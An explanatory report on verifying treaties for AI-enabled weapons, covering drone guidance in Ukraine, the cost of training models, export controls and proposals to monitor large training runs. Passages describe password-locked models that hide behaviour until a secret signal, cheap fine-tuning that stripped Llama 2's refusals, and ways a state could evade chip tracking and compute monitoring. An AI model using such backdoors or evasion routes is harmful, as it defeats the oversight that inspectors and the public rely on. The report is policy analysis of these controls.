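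Engineers would surround the drone's chip with a casing that supplies an encryption key. When they loaded the model, the chip would encrypt it with that key. They would then blow fuses inside the casing so that the chip could not accept another model. Inputs and outputs would also pass through the encryption, so the model would never be in memory in a form that a thief could read. Cutting into the casing to reach the chip would destroy the key, and the model would stop working.

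The researchers do not know whether such a casing could endure normal use. If vibration or heat deformed it, an honest state's drone would fail. They also mention a chip that stores the model with a random half of its bits reversed and calculates inside the memory, but this may be impractical. Both designs are meant to protect the model, so inspectors would need another way to stop State B from editing the control program.

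Permanent pairing would also mean that State B had to replace the chip to correct a fault in the model or train it to recognise a new enemy vehicle. During a war in which both sides keep adapting, State B might lose more from this than from the constraint itself.

### Which options work against which route

The table applies the researchers' options to the three routes. For secret training, it covers only the case where State B puts the new system on undeclared drones, because a system loaded onto declared drones would face the same checks as any other swapped model.

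| Check | Software change | Model swap | Secret training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no access to the weapon | Works if the barrier is in the wiring | Works | No effect |
| Hardware too weak for autonomy | Works until State B replaces the hardware | Works unless a small enough model exists | No effect |
| Fingerprint of the model | Misses the change unless it also covers the control program | Detects it at the next inspection | No effect |
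| Drone that accepts only one model | Misses the change | Prevents it | No effect |
| Rules enforced by the chip | Works if the chip itself requires approval | Works only if the chip can recognise people independently | No effect |
| Recordings | Reveal it after an attack | Reveal it after an attack if they include images | None exist; wreckage may help |

The last column matters most for a state that can afford to build a separate force. None of these checks would prevent this, and State A would have to rely on intelligence to find the drones. But the checks could still be worthwhile if they forced State B to undertake a project that takes months and employs hundreds of people, instead of an edit that takes one night.

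### Why the rating stays low after five years

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" if states adopted them today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. By comparison, it expects rules on computing in data centres to go from unverifiable to verifiable over the same period. These ratings are the researchers' approximate judgements.

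The rating is low mainly because of the transparency-security tradeoff. Inspections that would prove how the hardware works could also expose information that weakens a state's security, so states will probably refuse them. Neutron measurements under the INF Treaty eased this tradeoff for missiles, but equivalent methods for drones are still speculative.

An additional difficulty with checks on use is that they are hard to automate. Ideally, a computer would examine the recordings and report only whether the state had complied. A program could perhaps confirm that an approval came before each shot, but writing one that judges whether an attack respected the law of war would be far harder. Human evaluators would have to watch the recordings instead, and they would learn about State B's equipment, personnel and tactics. Delaying their review for years would reduce the harm to State B, but other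 states might not trust such a slow system.

The researchers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that treaties might need to cover very sensitive military uses in detail. A modest rule on a few types of weapon could be easier to verify than their rating implies.

### The lack of an objective measurement

Fujimoto and Benz argue that arms control has depended on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against an objective standard. They say no comparable test can reveal in advance that an AI system will do something harmful, even if inspectors have unlimited access to it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to explain the inner workings of models in terms people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

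A hash can show objectively whether a file has changed, but not whether inspectors were right to approve it. To find out whether a model recognises people correctly, inspectors would have to test it on many images. But State B could train the model to mislabel people only when it receives a secret signal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns of such "password-locked" abilities. Inspectors who did not know the signal could run thousands of tests and find nothing wrong.

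Fujimoto and Benz's objection therefore applies fully to the model but much less to the control program. A competent inspector with access could read that program and see whether it included the approval step. If a treaty relied on that step alone and required it for every attack, no one would need to predict how a model behaves.

Fujimoto and Benz recommend research into compute as something inspectors could measure. They suspect that the amount of compute is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, but leave this for others to test. The relationship might hold for large models that plan operations, but it is unlikely to hold for the small models on drones.

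### Buyers who demand tests

Governments that import weapons could demand some of these checks without waiting for a treaty. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026) summarises a policy brief on Africa by George Gor and Kofi Yeboah, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI. African buyers often have to rely on what a supplier tells them about how a weapon identifies targets and when it holds fire. By one count, the African Union and 19 African countries acquired 167 drone systems with autonomous features between 2000 and 2024, though some may not have been AI-enabled weapons.

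In their brief, Gor and Yeboah call for purchase contracts that require suppliers to declare a weapon's autonomous functions and targeting limits, share test evidence, and report incidents and significant changes. Independent assessors would test the weapon on delivery and after each update. If the supplier's claims proved false, the buyer could suspend or end the contract. Few African states could afford to do this alone, so Gor and Yeboah propose regional assessors who would examine sensitive systems under controlled access. They cite the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for sharing such work. Setting the same contract conditions would also give buyers more bargaining power where there are few suppliers.

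Testing after every update covers changes made between occasional inspections, and a contract creates an immediate penalty for a breach. A supplier, unlike a rival military, also has a commercial reason to grant access. But the assessors would have as much trouble as any other inspectors finding hidden behaviour in a model.

The proposal is also meant to protect buyers from their suppliers, whereas State A needs protection from State B. If State B imported its drones and only the manufacturer could alter their software, the manufacturer could hinder State B by refusing to remove the approval step. State B could get around this by writing its own software or fitting the drones with a guidance computer from another supplier.

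## Drone guidance in Ukraine and the cost of building a new system

Companies in Ukraine already mass-produce guidance computers of this kind. They sell dozens of systems, many of which fit a wide range of small attack drones. The war provides the best public evidence of what it takes to build an AI-enabled weapon, but much of it comes from manufacturers promoting their products.

### What a guidance module does

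Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the video and control links as the drone nears its target. A guidance module, typically a small computer with a camera, takes over for the final approach.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the TFL-1, a guidance module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that controls roughly the last 500 metres of a drone's flight. In a field outside Kyiv, a pilot flew a drone towards an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. He selected the car and saw a red flash on his monitor confirming that the drone had locked on. He then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

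The TFL-1 would comply with the agreement between States A and B because a human chooses the target before the drone takes over. Unlike the TFL-1, other modules also search for targets. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, a rival product, AURA AI, finds and outlines possible targets, then homes in on one after the operator confirms the attack. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the think tank CSIS, describes another module, ZIR, that can recognise infantry as well as vehicles. In drones with such modules, the operator's confirmation may be the only step left to a human.

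### How well the modules work

Ukraine's government ran its first large comparative trial of these modules in September 2026. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts.

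A module that hits its target half the time would pass a single-attempt test half the time, so one pass proves little. With six passes out of seven, the typical module probably hits more than half the time, at least on a test range. The ministry also says successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold during the year, but it doesn't give the starting number.

The Fourth Law and its partner Vyriy, which make the TFL-1 guidance module, say it multiplies successful hits by two to four and adds about 10% to the cost of a drone. When they announced this, Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. CSIS reports a similar improvement, with hit rates rising from 10–20% to 70–80%, but relies largely on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers.

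An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly failed to find targets that human pilots could see, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. An unconstrained system would have to find targets as well as follow and hit them, but the state trial mainly tested whether a drone could follow and hit a vehicle.

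### Whether any of these drones are autonomous

Ukraine's ministry says a human still makes every decision to strike. The strongest evidence of a fully autonomous weapon in the war concerns a Russian drone called the V2U. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has "likely" used it in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. The drones also appeared to select their own targets and coordinate as a group using visual markings. Russia has kept using them despite civilian casualties.

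Euromaidan Press came to the opposite conclusion after interviewing more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, who said fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet. The disagreement is partly about what counts as fully autonomous. One developer said building a system that works reliably at scale is still extremely difficult, while another said both sides already have the capability but seldom use it. For the purposes of a treaty, a drone that picks its own targets is autonomous even if it picks them badly, so the V2U would count if Bondar is right.

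Manufacturers sometimes exaggerate how autonomous their weapons are. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe Russia's Lancet as a drone that independently identifies its targets, but Ukrainian specialists told Bondar that footage of one widely advertised Lancet strike looked more like a human had steered the drone to the end. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, predicted that thousands of autonomous interceptors could be in service by the end of 2026. The deputy defence minister said in the same report that such a system did not yet exist, though Ukraine had partly implemented it in some devices.

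Armies also have practical reasons to keep an operator. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that a drone flying 200 km on its own could go wrong on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians. State B would take the same risk if it deleted the approval step. It might accept that in a desperate war, but it would have good reason to test the altered drones first.

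### Prices, numbers and chips

The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module cost around $50 to $100. A complete Vyriy drone with the module sold for 18,500 hryvnias, or about $450, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

Other suppliers charge much more. *Ukraine to receive 33,000 AI strike kits for combat drones* (Katsimon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon had agreed to pay the US-German company Auterion around $50 million for 33,000 kits, or about $1,500 for each set of computer, camera and radio. A later Auterion deal covers 50,000 drones for $100 million, according to Assodigitale's *Ucraina, accordo da 100 milioni per dotare 50.000 droni di IA* (2026), an Italian summary of reports by Reuters and Ars Technica. The guidance software runs on an $18 chip, but the drone costs about $2,000 with AI and $400 without it, so most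 of the difference must pay for something other than the processor.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones in total. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought the following year. By July 2026, factories were making tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month, according to the trade site DroneXL (2026). The defence ministry says more than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI drones and that its forces use over 70 types of AI system to attack targets (LB.ua, *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets*, 2026).

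These drones do not need expensive data-centre chips. Euromaidan Press reports that most developers use the Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer. Bondar analysed 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian drones and other unmanned systems. US companies made 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory, mostly ordinary commercial parts that reached Russia despite sanctions.

### Where the data come from, and how fast new versions appear

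Developers train the models on footage from their own drones, on pictures from social media and on military archives. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry has built a large collection of labelled images with help from volunteers and private companies. A manufacturer can ask for footage that matches its drone's camera and usual altitude, then train a model inside the ministry's protected computing system without exposing the sensitive data.

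Data may be the hardest part to obtain. Developers told Euromaidan Press that finding, sorting and labelling footage is among the most expensive and time-consuming parts of the work. A state at peace has no combat footage of its own, and footage from elsewhere may not be good enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

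A company with a working model can change it quickly. CSIS reports that fitting the ZIR module to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. The team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new threat, then updates every station remotely. Zvook is not a weapon, but a drone maker could distribute a new model in much the same way.

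New drones can take months to develop. The Fourth Law and the drone maker TAF Industries began a joint project in spring 2026 and had a drone on sale by July. An interceptor that attacks other drones went from prototype to combat in under a year, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*. All these companies had an army ready to test their products in battle, so a peacetime programme might take longer.

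If State B retrained its models every few weeks, inspectors who compared software fingerprints would get constant false alarms. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia cannot copy it from captured drones, and the encryption would also hinder investigators.

### Training a small recognition model

To build a new system for its drones, State B would need only a small model that recognises people and vehicles. Ukrainian engineers increasingly start with free vision software and existing models, which saves much of the work. They have also found that several small models, each trained for a particular kind of footage, work better than one large model.

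The makers quote prices but not development budgets, so the cost of the model is uncertain. Training it certainly takes little compute. To use invented but realistic numbers, if training takes 30 billion operations per picture and developers show the model 100,000 pictures 300 times each, the total is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single data-centre chip could perform within a day. There are no reliable staff figures, but Ukraine's experience suggests that a small company can do the work.

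### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

State B could download a large language model and adapt it to sift intelligence or help plan attacks. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama. They used a model with 13 billion weights and about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool intended to gather and process intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them on someone who already had the file.

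ChatBIT shows that Llama can be adapted for military use, but not that the result is a useful weapon. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list it as demonstrated rather than deployed. They also list Defense Llama, an American military version of Llama. According to Bondar, Russia has adopted this approach more widely. It adapts Llama, the French company Mistral's models, and China's Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use instead of building large models from scratch.

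The researchers did not publish a budget for ChatBIT. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word, so if each record had 500 words and the researchers trained on each one three times, training took about 10¹⁹ floating-point operations. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 on fine-tuning that largely stopped Meta's Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests. Making a model competent at military planning would cost more, mainly because it requires suitable data and experts to judge the answers.

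State B would lose some capability by using an open-weight model, though perhaps not much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average lag of about three months. Both estimates rely on standard tests, which may not reveal weaknesses that would matter in a command post, and the gap changes with each major release.

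### Training a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 million times as much as the small recognition model in the example above. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI's researchers found that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 each year and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027.

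Matching a slightly older model can be much cheaper. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model in 2024 used 2,048 chips for about two months, at a rental cost of $5.6 million. That figure excludes the company's earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek also released the weights, so a state could download a model of that quality.

Many states are far from being able to train frontier AI models, as Russia's plans show. Its official strategy aims to expand national computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations per second) by 2030. Running continuously at full efficiency, the smaller capacity would take almost nine years to perform GPT-4's training, and the larger one nearly eight months. The comparison is rough because computing capacity depends on the precision the calculations require.

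| | Small recognition model | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Modules sell for about $50 to $1,500; development budgets unpublished | Under $200 to remove refusals; no budget published for ChatBIT | Over $100 million for GPT-4 |
| **Compute** | About 10¹⁸ FLOP in the example | Around 10¹⁹ FLOP for ChatBIT, if the assumptions hold | About 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 |
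| **Data** | Labelled pictures, preferably from combat | 100,000 dialogue records for ChatBIT | Trillions of words |
| **Staff** | No reliable count; small companies manage it | Six researchers named for ChatBIT | Hundreds |
| **Time** | Weeks to fit a module to a new drone; months for a new product | No published figure; probably days or weeks of computing | Months of training after long preparation |

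State B would have little reason to train a frontier model just to escape the constraint. Such a model is far too large for a small drone, and an open one might be good enough for a command post. State B could take either of the cheaper routes without approaching the scale of computing that monitoring proposals cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), for example, deliberately limits its scheme to computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months.

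### Producing and testing a force

A trained model becomes a military threat only when State B has enough drones to use it. The Russian Molniya attack drone illustrates how mass production makes a project easier to detect. According to Bondar, civilian engineers and volunteers developed it in garages, and the state later paid for mass production. A foreign intelligence service would have had little chance of noticing the garage work, but could more easily have noticed the government contract, the purchases of motors and batteries, and the factory.

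Ukraine's production grew from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, and the number of companies rose from seven to more than 500. At the prices above, a secret force of 100,000 AI-guided drones would cost State B between $45 million and $200 million, not including storage, launch crews and, in some cases, warheads. Even the lower figure probably far exceeds the cost of training a small recognition model.

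But State B already owns its 1,000 declared drones. If they lacked suitable computers, fitting them with new modules would cost up to $100,000 at The Fourth Law's price, or about $1.5 million at Auterion's. If they already had suitable computers, State B would need only new software. It would have paid for the visible parts of the force (the airframes, warheads and trained crews) before the violation began, as the agreement allowed.

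Drone tests are also less conspicuous than missile tests were. The Fourth Law tests its drones every day, and the team that NPR visited had a few people, a fold-out table and the old car. Such a test would be hard to tell from hobby flying in satellite images. This is a further reason to doubt Gubrud and Altmann's claim that testing would be hard to hide. The claim may still hold for large swarms, which CSIS described as being in small-scale experiments.

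Thorough testing would nonetheless add time and some risk of discovery. The head of Vermeer, a company that makes drone navigation systems for Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that image matching was one piece and "35 other things" also had to work. State B would want to test its system in snow, smoke and darkness, and against people in different uniforms. It could skip these tests and accept more failures, but then it might be less sure of gaining anything from the violation. That doubt may matter as much for deterrence as the cost of building the system.

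### What export controls can add

Governments could try to raise State B's costs by using export controls to deny it foreign models, data and software. These controls require companies to obtain a licence before sending listed goods, software or technical information abroad. Many countries base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and on civilian technology with military uses. In 2026, Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI found that these rules' coverage of AI is open to interpretation.

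Under the rules, a model may count as software or as technology. Software generally needs a licence if it was "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item, such as a weapon. Technology needs one if it is "required" for the item to reach its controlled performance. A targeting model built for an attack drone would probably meet one of these tests. A general model that recognises vehicles in aerial pictures might not, even if State B intended to put it on the same drone.

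Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they would rarely qualify for control. Training data are a more promising target. Raw footage reveals little about its purpose, but once people select and label it, the labels may show what the developer wants a model to do. Brockmann notes that many arms makers collect their own data or commission a special set, which makes it easier to show that the data serve a controlled weapon.

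These controls generally exempt information in the public domain, so they would do little to stop State B from downloading an open-weight model. "Catch-all" rules also cover unlisted items, but only if the items are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. They would not apply to State B if it were under no embargo and wanted a model only for conventional drones.

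Enforcement is difficult even where the rules clearly apply. A company can send a model or data set abroad electronically, leaving nothing for a customs officer to inspect, so authorities have to rely on audits and digital forensics. Some researchers may not realise that they are exporting anything controlled. Even physical goods are hard to stop, as the American components in Russian drones show.

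Brockmann suggests that states specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, possibly including fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on what "required" and "specially designed" mean for models and data. They could also list particular technologies, such as facial recognition, and extend the military-use rules to more high-risk destinations. He accepts that controls on all widely applicable models and data would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

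The controls would be most useful for labelled combat data, which are expensive to produce and hard to replace with public pictures. Ukraine's protected system is probably a stronger barrier than a licence, because developers train their models where the data are stored. If State B had no comparable data, it might have to spend months staging and labelling scenes, or accept a less reliable system. It would not need an export licence for anything it developed at home, and it could delete the approval step without any new data.

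## Proposals to monitor large training runs

Export controls would not stop State B from training a model at home. But if State B wanted its own frontier model to direct a campaign, it would need many specialised chips, and other states could look for them. Several research groups have proposed ways to find them. These groups wrote mainly about the most advanced general-purpose AI, and some worry more about losing control of such systems than about war. Their methods therefore cover only some of the ways State B could escape its constraint.

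### Why chips are easier to watch than data or algorithms

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. A state can hide data and algorithms on a disk, but computing hardware takes up space, draws power and costs a lot of money. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative therefore considers compute the easiest of the three to control. Specialised AI chips are also so much faster than ordinary processors that a state could hardly train a large model without them.

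Few companies can make these chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but a state would struggle to build one in secret.

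Large clusters of chips are also conspicuous because they use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat. Nvidia's H100, a chip researchers often use as a unit of computing capacity, draws up to 700 watts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs at least 70 megawatts before cooling, and nearly all of it leaves the building as heat. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car draws.

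### What other states can see without permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres. A state could use five of them without permission from the state it is monitoring. It could use satellites to photograph cooling equipment and detect heat. It could also study electricity use, check customs records for unusual chip imports, trace large payments to chip suppliers, and encourage insiders to report violations.

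State B could counter each of these methods. It could put the data centre underground, pump the heat into a lake, or build next to a power station, where heavy electricity use would attract no attention. It could buy through shell companies, or avoid imports by using older chips or making its own. Wasil and colleagues add that electricity data give only a rough estimate of how many operations a site performs, so the data may reveal only large violations.

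Insiders could report activity that satellites miss. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and three people who exposed misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. But an engineer who reported a secret military project to a foreign body might be charged with treason, and State B could cut its staff off from outsiders. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person, which would at least give employees a chance to speak.

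### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty. MIRI is an American group that wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. The draft does not concern weapons, but it gives unusually specific numbers.

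Under the proposed treaty, states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect. The threshold for the ban is somewhat below the compute used to train the leading open models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-4 took about 20 times the limit.

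Each state would also register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This cut-off is linked to the training thresholds by a short formula:

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *p* × *u*)

Here *t* is the time a training run takes, *C* is the number of operations it requires, *n* is the number of chips, *p* is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and *u* is the share of that capacity the developer uses. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so *u* is below 100%. If it is 40%, sixteen H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. They would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

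Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days to reach the level that requires approval and two years to reach the banned level because they assume 50% utilisation and a lower precision at which the chips work twice as fast. On either assumption, the owner of an unregistered cluster could reach the first level but would need years to reach the second.

A state that hid a larger cluster would need far less time. The table uses the same formula, assuming 40% utilisation, and includes Scher and colleagues' judgement of how easily others could find each cluster.

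| H100s in the cluster | Ease of finding it | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 18 days | 5 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult below this size | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | Easy | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

A cluster of around 1,000 chips is the weak point because a training run on it could break the ban within a month, and nobody can be confident of finding it. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $31 million, which most armed forces could afford. Once State B had switched on such a cluster, State A would have only weeks to discover it and respond. State A would have a better chance earlier, while State B was acquiring the chips.

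### Keeping track of the chips

Under MIRI's draft agreement, states would have 120 days to declare their clusters, giving the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that a state could not report working chips as broken and install them somewhere else.

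Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, so they could compare the number produced with the number registered or destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Chips would give them a physical quantity to check, which small models do not. The comparison would be less reliable for chips sold before the treaty, which governments would have to trace through sales records, interviews with the technicians who build data centres and, if necessary, police investigations. State A would have to trust State B's police to search for a secret cluster run by their own government, or insist on sending inspectors with them.

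*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. The simplest method is to send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. States could start this almost immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

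Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply must come from less than 1,000 km away. Several servers could narrow the area without revealing the exact site. But if State B extracted the key, it could move the chip and leave another computer to send the replies. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 guide to Scher and Thiergart's work, says the security of current chips was not designed to withstand such an attacker.

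### Checking what declared chips are doing

A register shows where chips are, but it doesn't show whether they are being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification that could help determine how chips are being used. They intend each layer to be able to reveal a violation on its own, so a state would have to defeat all six to avoid detection.

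| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records what it runs | Untrusted suppliers could build in back doors |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that passes between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how hard the chips worked | Analysts need separate computers that both sides trust |
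| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted signals reveal hidden work | Other governments cannot easily confirm the findings |

The first layer relies on attestation, in which hardware provides tamper-evident proof of what software it ran. When a program loads, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key. An inspector can check the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved program. Some chips already have such features to protect customers from hackers. Using them for a treaty is harder because the chip's owner may be the one trying to cheat, and can work on the chip for months in a laboratory.

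Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative for existing chips, in which a second, secure processor beside the AI chip would save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. A casing around both could destroy the AI chip if anyone opened it. The researchers think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During the run, the operator would save the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in each interval. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from the saved weights, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the operator had invented part of the record to conceal other work, repeating that part should produce different weights.

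Inspectors would not need to repeat much of the run. If the operator had falsified 5% of the intervals, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one of them. Comparing the results is less clear-cut in practice, because chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation. Baker and colleagues also list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. Both states also need a data centre that neither can use to steal the other's models, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

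Inspectors would then check that the chips could not have done anything significant besides the declared work. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s running at 40% utilisation. In 30 days they perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the operator can document 95% of these, about 5 × 10²³ are unexplained, which is half of what a forbidden run requires. After two months, the unexplained operations would be enough for a whole run. Inspectors at large sites would therefore need very precise accounts and would have to add up the gaps over time.

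One proposal is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate with each other. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while a group of chips running a finished language model needs to receive and send little more than text. Inspectors could allow, for example, 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The operator could still serve customers but could not efficiently combine the groups for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart regard this approach as especially promising because inspectors would not have to read any code.

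### How soon these methods could work

States could install specialised monitoring hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked, where computers could test sensitive material without revealing it, to meet the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's five-year forecast for rules on data centres. The Initiative made this forecast despite assuming rapid gains in efficiency and almost no penalty for spreading training over distant sites.

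Baker and colleagues are also fairly optimistic. They found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but caution that a state could probably evade the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart are less confident, and say it is difficult to verify that known chips are not being used for a large training run. These assessments are not fully independent, because Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and Baker's.

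MIRI's draft cites a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough for this purpose would take two to five years to develop. Written more than a year later, the draft reports no known significant progress and keeps the same estimate. The two to five years would begin only when governments made the effort. States that wanted monitoring sooner would have to rely on inspectors inside the data centres.

### What the thresholds would mean for State B

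Such a regime would catch State B if it tried to train a frontier model from scratch to plan attacks. A training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 100 years on 16 chips, so State B would have to use a declared data centre, where inspectors would see the run, or hide a much larger cluster.

Its other options would remain well below the thresholds. The small recognition model in the earlier example took about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the amount that would require approval. Sixteen H100s could train it in under three minutes. The fine-tuning behind ChatBIT, at an estimated 10¹⁹ FLOP, would take the same chips less than half an hour. Deleting the approval step from a drone's control program requires no training.

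Lower thresholds would not solve this, because covering the recognition model would mean monitoring individual gaming computers, including those used by many students, hospitals and small companies. The commentary on MIRI's draft suggests excluding "obviously-safe" systems, such as image recognition. That is reasonable in a treaty against superintelligence, because a program that labels pictures does not pose that danger, but it would exempt the kind of program State B needs for its drones.

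The draft would not remove open-weight models either. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models they have already downloaded, and hope only to prevent large modifications. State B could fine-tune a downloaded model for its command post within the limit of 10²³ FLOP, or choose a run small enough to need no approval.

Even when a training run is declared, inspectors might learn little about its military purpose. If they saw the training data, they could recognise thousands of labelled pictures of soldiers, but a general language model learns from much the same text whether it will draft contracts or rank targets. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their methods could support. Once inspectors have established which model, data and code an operator used, they can test them. For weapons, those tests could still miss behaviour that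 appears only in response to a secret signal.

### How a fixed threshold loses its value

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the number required had fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²², and nobody would need approval to train it. A cheater with 16 chips would need five years for a 10²⁴ FLOP run today, but after waiting two years at that rate of progress could train an equally capable model in about 200 days.

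Progress can also come suddenly. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing requirement by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some AI research and restrict training runs above 10²² FLOP to methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical director could also lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to keep the change.

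A research ban would probably do little to limit weapons. Much of the progress on small recognition models comes from people who want them to run on phones, cars and cameras. Work that lets a car detect pedestrians with less computing power also makes it easier for a drone to find people. MIRI's draft is meant to be narrow, and it explicitly protects uses such as self-driving cars.

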